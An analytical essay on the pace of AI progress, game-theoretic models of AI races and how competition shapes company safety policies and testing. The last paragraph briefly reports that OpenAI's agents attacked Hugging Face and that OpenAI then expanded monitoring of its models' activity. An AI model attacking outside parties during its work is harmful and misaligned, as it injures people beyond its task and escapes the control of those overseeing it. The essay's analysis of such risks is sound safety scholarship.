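### What remains of the critics' case

Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". His more lasting argument is that these systems are unreliable in situations unlike their training, and that making them larger will not fix this. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, is a fair test of that claim. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November, Fable 5.2 had scored 79% with the standard software. This is strong evidence against a fixed limit, although developers have had time to train on similar games.

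Other results support Marcus. Fable 5.2 did poorly in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, found that the model mistook ordinary setbacks for traps, negotiated badly and struggled with its memory. On a benchmark of legal work, Fable 5.2's score rose only from 6.4% to 7.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 8.6%. Epoch AI had also found little sign in its board-game test that models learn from experience. Progress on such work may be slow even while the overall index rises quickly.

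Toby Ord raises the separate problem that much of the recent progress may have come from using more computation for each answer. If this has been the main source, progress should slow once customers will no longer pay for longer answers.

Fable 5.2 provides evidence on both sides. Its score on AutomationBench, a test of automated office work, rose from 42.5% to 51.4%, which thezvi attributes essentially to spending more. But Anthropic also cut the price to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the model generates text up to 30% faster than its predecessor. Even at a lower price per token, an answer can still cost more if the model writes more tokens. To test Ord's explanation, researchers would need to compare old and new models at the same cost per completed task.

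Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of ruining the answer, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 0.1%, the formula gives an answer of 1,000 tokens about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens almost no chance. But it assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and correct it. Reasoning models do better when they write more because they can do this.

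LeCun's broader claim is that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 outperformed most purpose-built systems on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, and that its robotic skills extend to tasks it was never explicitly trained for. This is some evidence against LeCun's claim, but it comes from the model's developer and involves only a simulation. His claim is also about how far language models can go. They could improve quickly for years and still fall short of human ability, so a fast or steady pace of progress can't refute it.

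### Forecasts compared with results

Many experts expected slower progress than occurred. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the specialists gave it an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise does not prove that a forecaster was badly calibrated, but both groups also underestimated results on several other benchmarks.

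Extending the trend also underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025. METR's headline estimate at the time was that horizons doubled every seven months, which would have given the best model in September 2026 a horizon of about six hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is around a working week. METR had said the trend might be faster, but it had very little data to support this.

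The forecast from early 2026 was that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute, with horizons again doubling only every seven months by 2027. Even if that proved correct, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would have left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, and the slowdown would not undo that gain.

If the pace had fallen evenly through 2026 towards the old rate, the horizon would have grown from Claude Opus 4.5's 293 minutes to about 24 hours by early September. Astra's reported 40 hours is well above that. This rough comparison suggests that the slowdown had not begun on schedule. The forecast for 2027 has yet to be tested.

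Todd proposed two tests of whether Claude Mythos Preview marked the start of a new acceleration. If it did, its 80% time horizon should have been about six hours, and the next major releases should have been above the ECI trend. METR's result for Mythos was about four hours. The next two models to set an ECI record, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, were only 1.6 and 0.5 points above a line that Epoch AI fitted with both models included. On these tests, the public evidence by June favoured a steady pace. Fable 5.2's higher score in November is the first result that clearly favours acceleration.

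Measurable AI progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published this scenario, in which AI automates AI research during 2027, in April 2025. They later found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about two thirds of the predicted pace, so a year of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen months. Progress can therefore be faster than most experts expected and still slower than the best-known forecast of rapid change.

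### The slower spread into firms

Firms have adopted AI much more slowly than its abilities have grown. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, 3.7% of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% did two years later. That share nearly tripled, while the longest time horizon in METR's tables had grown about sixtyfold since GPT-4. The two growth rates are not directly comparable because a share can't exceed 100%, though adoption was still far below that limit. The bureau has since broadened its question, so its newer, higher figures are not comparable with these.

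Individual specialists can move much faster. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging help from AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution, and some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI's help. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious software flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

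Slow adoption is poor evidence that AI capabilities have stopped improving. A mathematician can try a new model the day it comes out and check its proof herself, but a firm may first have to connect the model to its records, change how people work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The models' weak results on real work, such as Epoch AI's own tasks, give firms another reason to wait. Slow adoption does delay the models' economic effects and the revenue developers need to pay for more computing power.

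## When competition becomes a race

Competition becomes a race when finishing first is worth so much that each side gains by taking more risk to go faster. Slow adoption makes finishing first less valuable. If firms take years to choose an AI supplier, a company that reaches a breakthrough second can still win many of them as customers, so it has little reason to take large risks to get there sooner.

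### How a race differs from other competition

Suppose a company can release a model today with a 10% chance that a fault ruins the company, or spend three months on tests that cut the chance to 2%. If it waits, a rival will release first. If coming second costs 5% of the product's value, waiting is worth about 93% of that value (0.98 × 95%) and releasing today is worth 90%, so the company should wait. If coming second costs 60%, waiting is worth only 39%, and the company should release. Waiting is the better choice only when coming second costs less than about 8%.

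Companies in ordinary market competition can be as fast and hostile as those in a race, but whoever comes second can still do well. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, expect progress in specialised AI to increase competitive pressure without setting off a winner-takes-all race, because no single advance is likely to transform its owner's position.

In an arms race, rivals usually compete over how many weapons they have. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) give the example of two navies, where one more ship matters less when each side has a hundred than when each has one. The race to build the first nuclear weapon was different because an almost finished bomb is of little use. They think AI has features of both, since partial progress is already valuable and a later breakthrough might be far more valuable.

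In a contest over adoption, whoever uses a technology most widely and well wins. A country could be second to build the best model and still gain more from AI than the country that was first.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It has five parts:

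- There are *n* teams. Each has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

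The number *e* measures the teams' enmity. At 0 they do not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. The capability range μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Start with the case in which no team knows any capability, including its own. That may seem odd, but a team can know its staff and budget without knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose all teams choose safety *s*, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so taking the rival's place gains it *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

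*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams and μ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is also 0.5. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. A team that chose 0.4 or 0.6 against a rival at 0.5 would get about 0.24, so neither team has reason to change its safety level.

Now suppose everyone knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly the value of winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking does not pay as long as

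*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, the highest at which the second team has no reason to overtake, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. In the two-team example, safety equals the lead. The lead is the gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1, which averages 1/3, so the expected risk of disaster is 2/3.

Both results match the formulas in the paper, which also covers teams that know only their own capability. The table shows what those formulas give when one number changes at a time.

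| Teams | Capability range (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams raises the risk, while reducing enmity between teams or making skill more important lowers it. They were more surprised that the risk also rises when teams have more information.

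The reason is that an informed team knows exactly how much a cut in safety would achieve. A team that knows nothing raises its chance of winning by only about 0.1 when it cuts its safety by 0.1, because in most cases it would have won or lost anyway. A team that knows it is 0.1 behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory by cutting slightly more than 0.1. The leader knows this too, and has to lower its own safety enough to make the attempt pointless. Information does help when the lead is large. But two teams without information would choose a safety level of 1/2, and the lead is larger than that in only one race out of four.

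In every version of the model, the most capable team wins, as it would if all the teams chose complete safety, so cutting safety does not change the winner. It does leave both teams worse off. With complete safety, each of the two teams would have a 50% chance of building a working AI, compared with 25% with no information and about 17% with full information. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore supports agreements between rivals even if they care only about themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a promise by the winner to share its profits, which has much the same effect as lower enmity because it makes losing less bad.

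### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether an agreement would hold depends on what each side gains by breaking it. The two-team example without information becomes one of two well-known games, depending on how large a cut the teams can make. The payoffs below, calculated from the model, are each team's percentage chance of building a working AI.

| Cut available | The team's choice | Payoff if the rival keeps complete safety | Payoff if the rival cuts |
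|---|---|---|---|
| Small (safety falls to 0.8) | Keep complete safety | 50 | 32 |
| Small | Cut | 54 | 40 |
| Large (safety falls to 0.5) | Keep complete safety | 50 | 13 |
| Large | Cut | 44 | 25 |

With the small cut, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each team does better by cutting whatever its rival does, so both cut and get 40 instead of 50. With the large cut, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could catch a hare alone. Each team then does best by matching its rival, staying cautious if the rival is cautious and cutting if the rival cuts.

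Promises do not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each team would gain by breaking its promise. Solving it takes inspections and a penalty for cheating. A penalty worth more than 8 points would make complete safety the better choice whatever the rival did. A penalty of 5 points would make it the better choice only for a team that expected its rival to be cautious, which would turn the game into a stag hunt.

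In a stag hunt, neither side needs the threat of a penalty to stay cautious, but each has to trust the other to do the same. With these payoffs, a team should stay cautious if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Inspections can help here too, by giving each side a reason to be that confident.

Neither team would jump from complete safety to half safety by itself, but when they can choose any level, both end up there because each small cut makes another worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet. An agreement with a clear line between stopping and continuing may therefore be easier to keep than one that allows small reductions in testing.

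*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which both games can arise. Two states each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race towards it, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states fear a rival's victory more than a loss of control, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. If they fear a loss of control more, the game can become a stag hunt, and if they fear it even more, both pause without needing to trust each other. In another possible outcome, the leader pauses while the state behind it races.

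The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% figure is a judgement based loosely on surveys of researchers. But the main result does not favour either side of the debate, because people who think catastrophe is unlikely can use the same model to argue that a pause would fail.

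Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it also raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. Both sides therefore have good reason to prefer a mutual pause, but this does not make them trust each other. An article on deterrence from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who think this way could accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

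### Competitors who can respond to each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and adjust. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which a team that ignores safety saves money and moves faster, but its risk of disaster grows with each round it plays unsafely. The outcome depends heavily on how soon a team can win. In a short race, the final prize is large compared with what a team earns along the way.

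In that model, a disaster ruins only the team that took the risk. Stafford and Trager object that reckless developers then drop out through a kind of natural selection, which cannot happen if a disaster hurts everyone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing such games take more risks when they are losing. They also respond to their opponent's latest move, so their general appetite for risk does not fully explain their choices. The rules may encourage some of this risk-taking. In the version described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), only a winner can suffer a setback from unsafe work, so a player who is behind has little to lose by speeding up. A company whose failure would also hurt its rivals is in a similar position, but how people play a laboratory game is weak evidence of how boards and governments would act.

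*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. At every moment, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate β. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as safety research.

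A firm that paces instead of racing gives up a fraction 1 − *g* of its speed. If it paces alone, it loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. If both firms pace, each loses only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's restraint makes up for part of the loss. There are three possible outcomes, depending on how these losses compare with the rate of disaster that racing would bring.

| Effective rate of disaster from racing | What can last | Example with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 |
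|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

In the lowest range, both firms earn more by racing, so they are not trapped, although the model does not count harm to others. The middle range resembles a stag hunt, and pacing lasts there because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. Faster safety research lowers both limits, to 0.2 and 0.4 when *g* is 0.8, so firms would pace at levels of danger at which they previously raced.

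Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. A firm that can work on a model for months before its rival finds out can build a lead that outweighs the later punishment. Information about rivals helps here because firms can respond to what they learn, so they can use it to catch a breach. In the earlier finding, information was dangerous because teams chose only once and could use it only to decide how much safety to give up. Openness about capabilities should therefore help competitors who are trying to keep an agreement, but it may increase the danger among those who have none.

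### Sharing technology

A leader might also persuade a rival to stop by sharing what it knows. In Stafford and Trager's model, two states accumulate AI knowledge, and the first to pass an unknown threshold makes a transformative breakthrough. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the proposed deal, the state that is behind stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap stays the same, the leader reaches the breakthrough first, and the other state gets useful technology without having to develop it. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

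Cash would not work as well. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and its rival, expecting this, would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the rival close enough to resume the race.

Whether both states accept the deal depends on the size of the gap between them. In one worked example with high stakes, both accept when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the state behind would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader no longer sees enough of a threat to share. Contrary to intuition, then, a commanding lead is not always the safest situation, though in other cases, where ordinary AI advances are worth less, a state that is far behind gives up.

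*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers complete sharing, in which companies publish every capability finding immediately. In that case, none of them can get ahead, so they have no reason to race, and they slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Real publication is late and incomplete, and Gan accepts that it would fall short of this ideal.

### When the assumptions fail

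Many of these models assume a finish line, safety work that slows a team down and, most importantly, one large prize. Gan distinguishes two reasons companies go too fast. They want to arrive first, and each takes into account only part of the danger it creates. In his example, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a shared limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

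In that example, one more month of delay at racing speed would remove 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard. Without a contest for the prize, a company would accept the delay if it removed as little as 0.75 points, so the prize must be very attractive to keep the companies racing. But Gan chose the prize's strength so that the companies would put half of their computing power into research, and took the 75% from another group's scenario. The result therefore doesn't show whether real companies behave like this.

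There may be no such prize. A January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute offers two reasons to doubt that a first superintelligence would give the United States a lasting monopoly: Chinese developers are close behind, and America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that espionage or independent discovery could also prevent a winner-takes-all outcome. If the loser in the two-team example still got 80% of the winner's benefit, enmity would be 0.2, and the risk with full information would fall from 67% to about 19%. Leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index have lately lasted weeks, which suggests that the penalty for being second has been low so far. But developers act on their beliefs, and those who expect AI to automate its own research may believe that the next lead will last much longer.

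A finish line is less important, since the firms Fudenberg and Koh study race without one. They do so because a firm profits from a lead for as long as it lasts.

Some safety work barely slows a team down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, if each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half a unit, the effect would be the same as doubling the capability range. In the two-team example, the risk would fall from 50% to zero without information and from 67% to 42% with it. If safety work raised the score, competition would push every team towards complete safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably is partly like this, since it makes the model easier to control and easier to sell. The pressure of a race falls instead on precautions that only cause delay, such as waiting another month for test results.

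Safety can also compete with speed for money and staff. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk. In this model, firms above a critical market size race even though they expect to lose, on average, from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) offers some reassurance about the number of competitors, since only the most competitive teams would find it worth entering a race in which losers get nothing.

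Competition can slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay a release to learn from its rivals' experiments. The firm that releases first takes on the burden of testing while its rivals learn from the results, so having many competitors is poor evidence of a race.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Because companies and governments act on what they believe, a false belief in a race could start a real one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that the language of racing may raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to neglect safety. They look for ways to describe AI development that would promote cooperation. CNAS (2019), an American security think tank, argues that the perception of a race is more dangerous to each country than falling behind.

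*Racing to the Precipice* illustrates this mechanism with a model of two teams that know each other's capabilities. If the teams come to believe that losing is twice as bad, so that enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk rises from 42% to 67%, even if the technology and the prize stay the same.

Some people who talk about a race stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who cited the danger of a Chinese victory to argue against AI safety regulation. The article is based largely on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his earlier warning. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) puts more weight on the role of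 officials and policy experts, who see AI as a security matter because of its military uses.

Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the language of a race "reflects real shifts in strategy", such as competition for scarce researchers and China's stated aim of leading the world in AI. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin criticises the idea that there is a finish line and that crossing it brings a permanent advantage, but agrees that the competition and its risks are real. This doesn't settle whether China is racing towards the same goal.

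The effect of talking about a race depends on which game the competitors are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that stops talking about a race still gains by cutting corners, and one that is cautious alone still loses. In a stag hunt, a rival that keeps announcing it must win at any cost can leave the other side without enough confidence to be cautious. The criticism is therefore strongest where both sides would prefer restraint if they could count on each other. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of players the same rules and payoffs, but telling one group that they are in a race and the other that they are managing a shared danger.

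## Competition between AI companies

Competition could speed up AI progress, and it could also lead companies to put less effort into safety. Either effect can happen without the other. For example, a company could buy more chips to catch a rival and still run every safety test it had planned. Another could skip tests to release a finished model sooner, which would not speed up its research.

### Changes of lead

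After GPT-4's long lead, the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder suggests that GPT-4 may have been an exceptional model that rivals took a long time to match, or that competition may have become much fiercer since.

The count includes models that beat an earlier model from the same company, so it overstates how often companies overtook each other. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. Two of those four changes in the lead were from one OpenAI model to another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for only 16 days, and the 90% interval around its score overlaps with those of o1 and o3, so it may never have been the best model.

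Frequent changes of lead are also weak evidence that rivalry speeds up progress, because the lead can change only when someone sets a record, and the number of records depends partly on how often developers release improvements. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, developers who release every two-point improvement will set seven records a year, while those who wait for seven-point improvements will set two, even though progress is equally fast in both cases.

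The record barely rose during the year GPT-4 led. Perhaps OpenAI had no close rival to push it, or perhaps nobody yet knew how to build a much better model. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since OpenAI's rivals had strong reasons to hurry and still took most of that year to catch up.

### Spending and hiring

Fear of losing customers can lead a company to invest more than its current sales justify. But to show that competition raises spending, one would have to know what a developer without rivals would spend. Such a developer might also invest heavily, because it could keep all the profits.

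Much of the money comes from companies that do not need to lead. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said publicly that they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and they are among the four companies that pay for most of the new data centres. They can earn money from AI whichever developer is ahead, so their investment depends more on total demand than on the race to lead. Siegler notes that both are still trying to build their own frontier models, but less vigorously than others.

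When chips are scarce, a developer that outbids a rival mostly gets chips that the rival would have used. Higher prices increase the total supply only after suppliers build more factories and data centres, which takes years. Similarly, a researcher who leaves Google for OpenAI strengthens one team and weakens another, although high pay may attract people from other fields, and researchers who move also spread what they know. Rivalry therefore probably affects the pace of a single company more than that of the whole field.

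### Release dates

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called them "dueling models" and said both companies were aiming at a wider range of professional work.

OpenAI and Anthropic releasing models on the same day could be a coincidence. By Amar Ujala's count, OpenAI released 14 models and Anthropic 12 in the first 46 weeks of the year, or about 230 working days. If the dates were unrelated, the expected number of shared dates would be about 0.7 (14 × 12/230), and the chance of at least one would be roughly even. That chance would be somewhat lower if the companies launched several models on the same day. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for releases only minutes apart, unless both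 companies tend to make announcements at the same hour.

Even if one company did time its launch to match the other's, its model must already have been ready or nearly ready. Clustered releases are good evidence that companies watch each other, but they do not show that either company finished its research sooner. If every developer brought every release forward by two weeks, the public frontier would be about half an ECI point higher on any given day but would rise no faster. An earlier release would speed up progress only if it helped the company start or finish its next model sooner, for example by bringing in revenue.

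### How rivalry can slow progress

Competing AI companies divide the available computing power among themselves. Estimates of the gain from a tenfold increase in training compute range from about 5.7 to 11.9 ECI points. If three equal developers pooled their chips for one training run, they would have three times the compute that each has alone and would gain between 2.7 and 5.7 points. This would be a one-time gain, equal to two to five months of progress at the recent pace.

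Competing companies also duplicate work. If three companies each test the same 100 ideas, they pay for 300 experiments but learn the results of only 100. Secrecy makes this worse, but companies expect it to hold their rivals back. That is why Anthropic did not want METR to publish the causes of Anthropic's speed-up. Secrecy seems to delay rivals only briefly, though. DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI released its first. But separate teams also try different approaches, so the whole field does not stop when one company chooses the wrong one.

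The advantage of pooling developers' chips is small compared with even a modest effect of rivalry on effort. If a merged developer worked 10% more slowly because it had no rivals, it would lose that whole advantage within about two to four years. No one has measured how rivalry affects effort, so competition could either speed up or slow down progress overall.

### Shorter testing

The best-known evidence that competition reduces safety effort is an April 2025 Financial Times report. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months to test GPT-4 but only days to test o3, and people familiar with the work said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the approach "reckless".

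OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, adds that reasoning methods let the company improve models more often and with less new training. OpenAI therefore planned to run automated tests often and have experts occasionally check that the tests measured the right things. Automated tests can run thousands of questions through a model overnight, so fewer days need not mean less testing. A small update may also need fewer tests than a new generation. But o3 was not a small update. It scored 4.4 ECI points above o1, and a gain of five points goes with a doubling of METR's time horizon.

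Missing tests are better evidence of reduced effort than shorter testing periods, which faster automated tests could explain. OpenAI had committed to customising its models to see how much they could help someone determined to misuse them, for example to make a biological weapon. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a result for GPT-4o, but none for newer models. Testers also sometimes worked on an unfinished version of a model, which OpenAI said was nearly identical to the final one.

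Rapid progress can weaken testing even when no company cuts corners. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but says that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, it doubled the interval between its scheduled evaluations to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The longer interval gives testers more time, but a model can improve further between tests.

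Shorter testing before release makes progress look faster. The ECI record rose by 20.9 points in the 25 months between the releases of GPT-4 and o3, or 10 points a year. If OpenAI finished GPT-4 six months before releasing it and o3 only a week before, the two models were almost 31 months apart, and the pace was 8.1 points a year. On these assumptions, shorter waits account for about a fifth of the measured pace over that period. Shorter waits cannot keep raising the measured pace, because a wait of a few days can hardly get any shorter.

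### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written policies under which a rival's behaviour can change their safeguards. OpenAI's policy has two danger levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new route, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development.

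| Policy | Starting point | How rivals can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic may loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
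| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before a High model's release and during a Critical model's development | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards | Anthropic will add stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a rival's release, it must rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also announce the change, which must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's are at 8 and a rival's are at 4. OpenAI may lower its own to just above 4. If the rival follows the same rule, it cannot respond by going lower, because OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger. Two companies that follow this rule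 therefore cannot repeatedly lower each other's safeguards, but a single company without it can lower the minimum for all the others.

The condition on overall risk is weaker when several companies rely on it. If a rival's model has already created a 10% risk of disaster and relaxing safeguards adds half a percentage point, each company can reasonably call its own contribution minor, but five companies that relax their safeguards add 2.5 points in total.

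Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its safety advisers judge whether a release is safe enough, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the advisers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

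Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, so when a model came close to one, the company could not make a strong case for others to act. Second, governments had moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. For example, a RAND report that Anthropic cites says that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

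In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

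This is the clearest case of a company citing competition as a reason to weaken a safety commitment. But it is Anthropic's account of its own motives, and blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a pause would cost too much money. Only part of the explanation concerns competition. Another part, that the thresholds are ambiguous, would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. Williams and Freund think the problem of acting alone is real, but point out that it is a reason for Anthropic to push harder for regulation.

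People also disagree about how binding the old promise was. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replies that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, the rewrite changed the company's behaviour less than its wording suggests, but it also removed the embarrassment that breaking a public promise would have caused.

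Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, and a later revision makes clear that it remains free to pause. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has largely replaced firm barriers to release with its own judgement about whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Anthropic also used to have to justify lowering its future safeguards because of what rivals were doing, whereas many stronger safeguards now apply only if rivals adopt them first or Anthropic is clearly ahead.

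### When safety effort grew

Competition can also spread precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar policies. In its new policy, Anthropic now also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

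OpenAI greatly increased its safety work after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI began monitoring far more of its models' activity, including all reinforcement learning with tools for its stronger models. Staff are expected to halt suspicious activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays, and estimated that monitoring increased the computing power used to run the monitored models by 20%.

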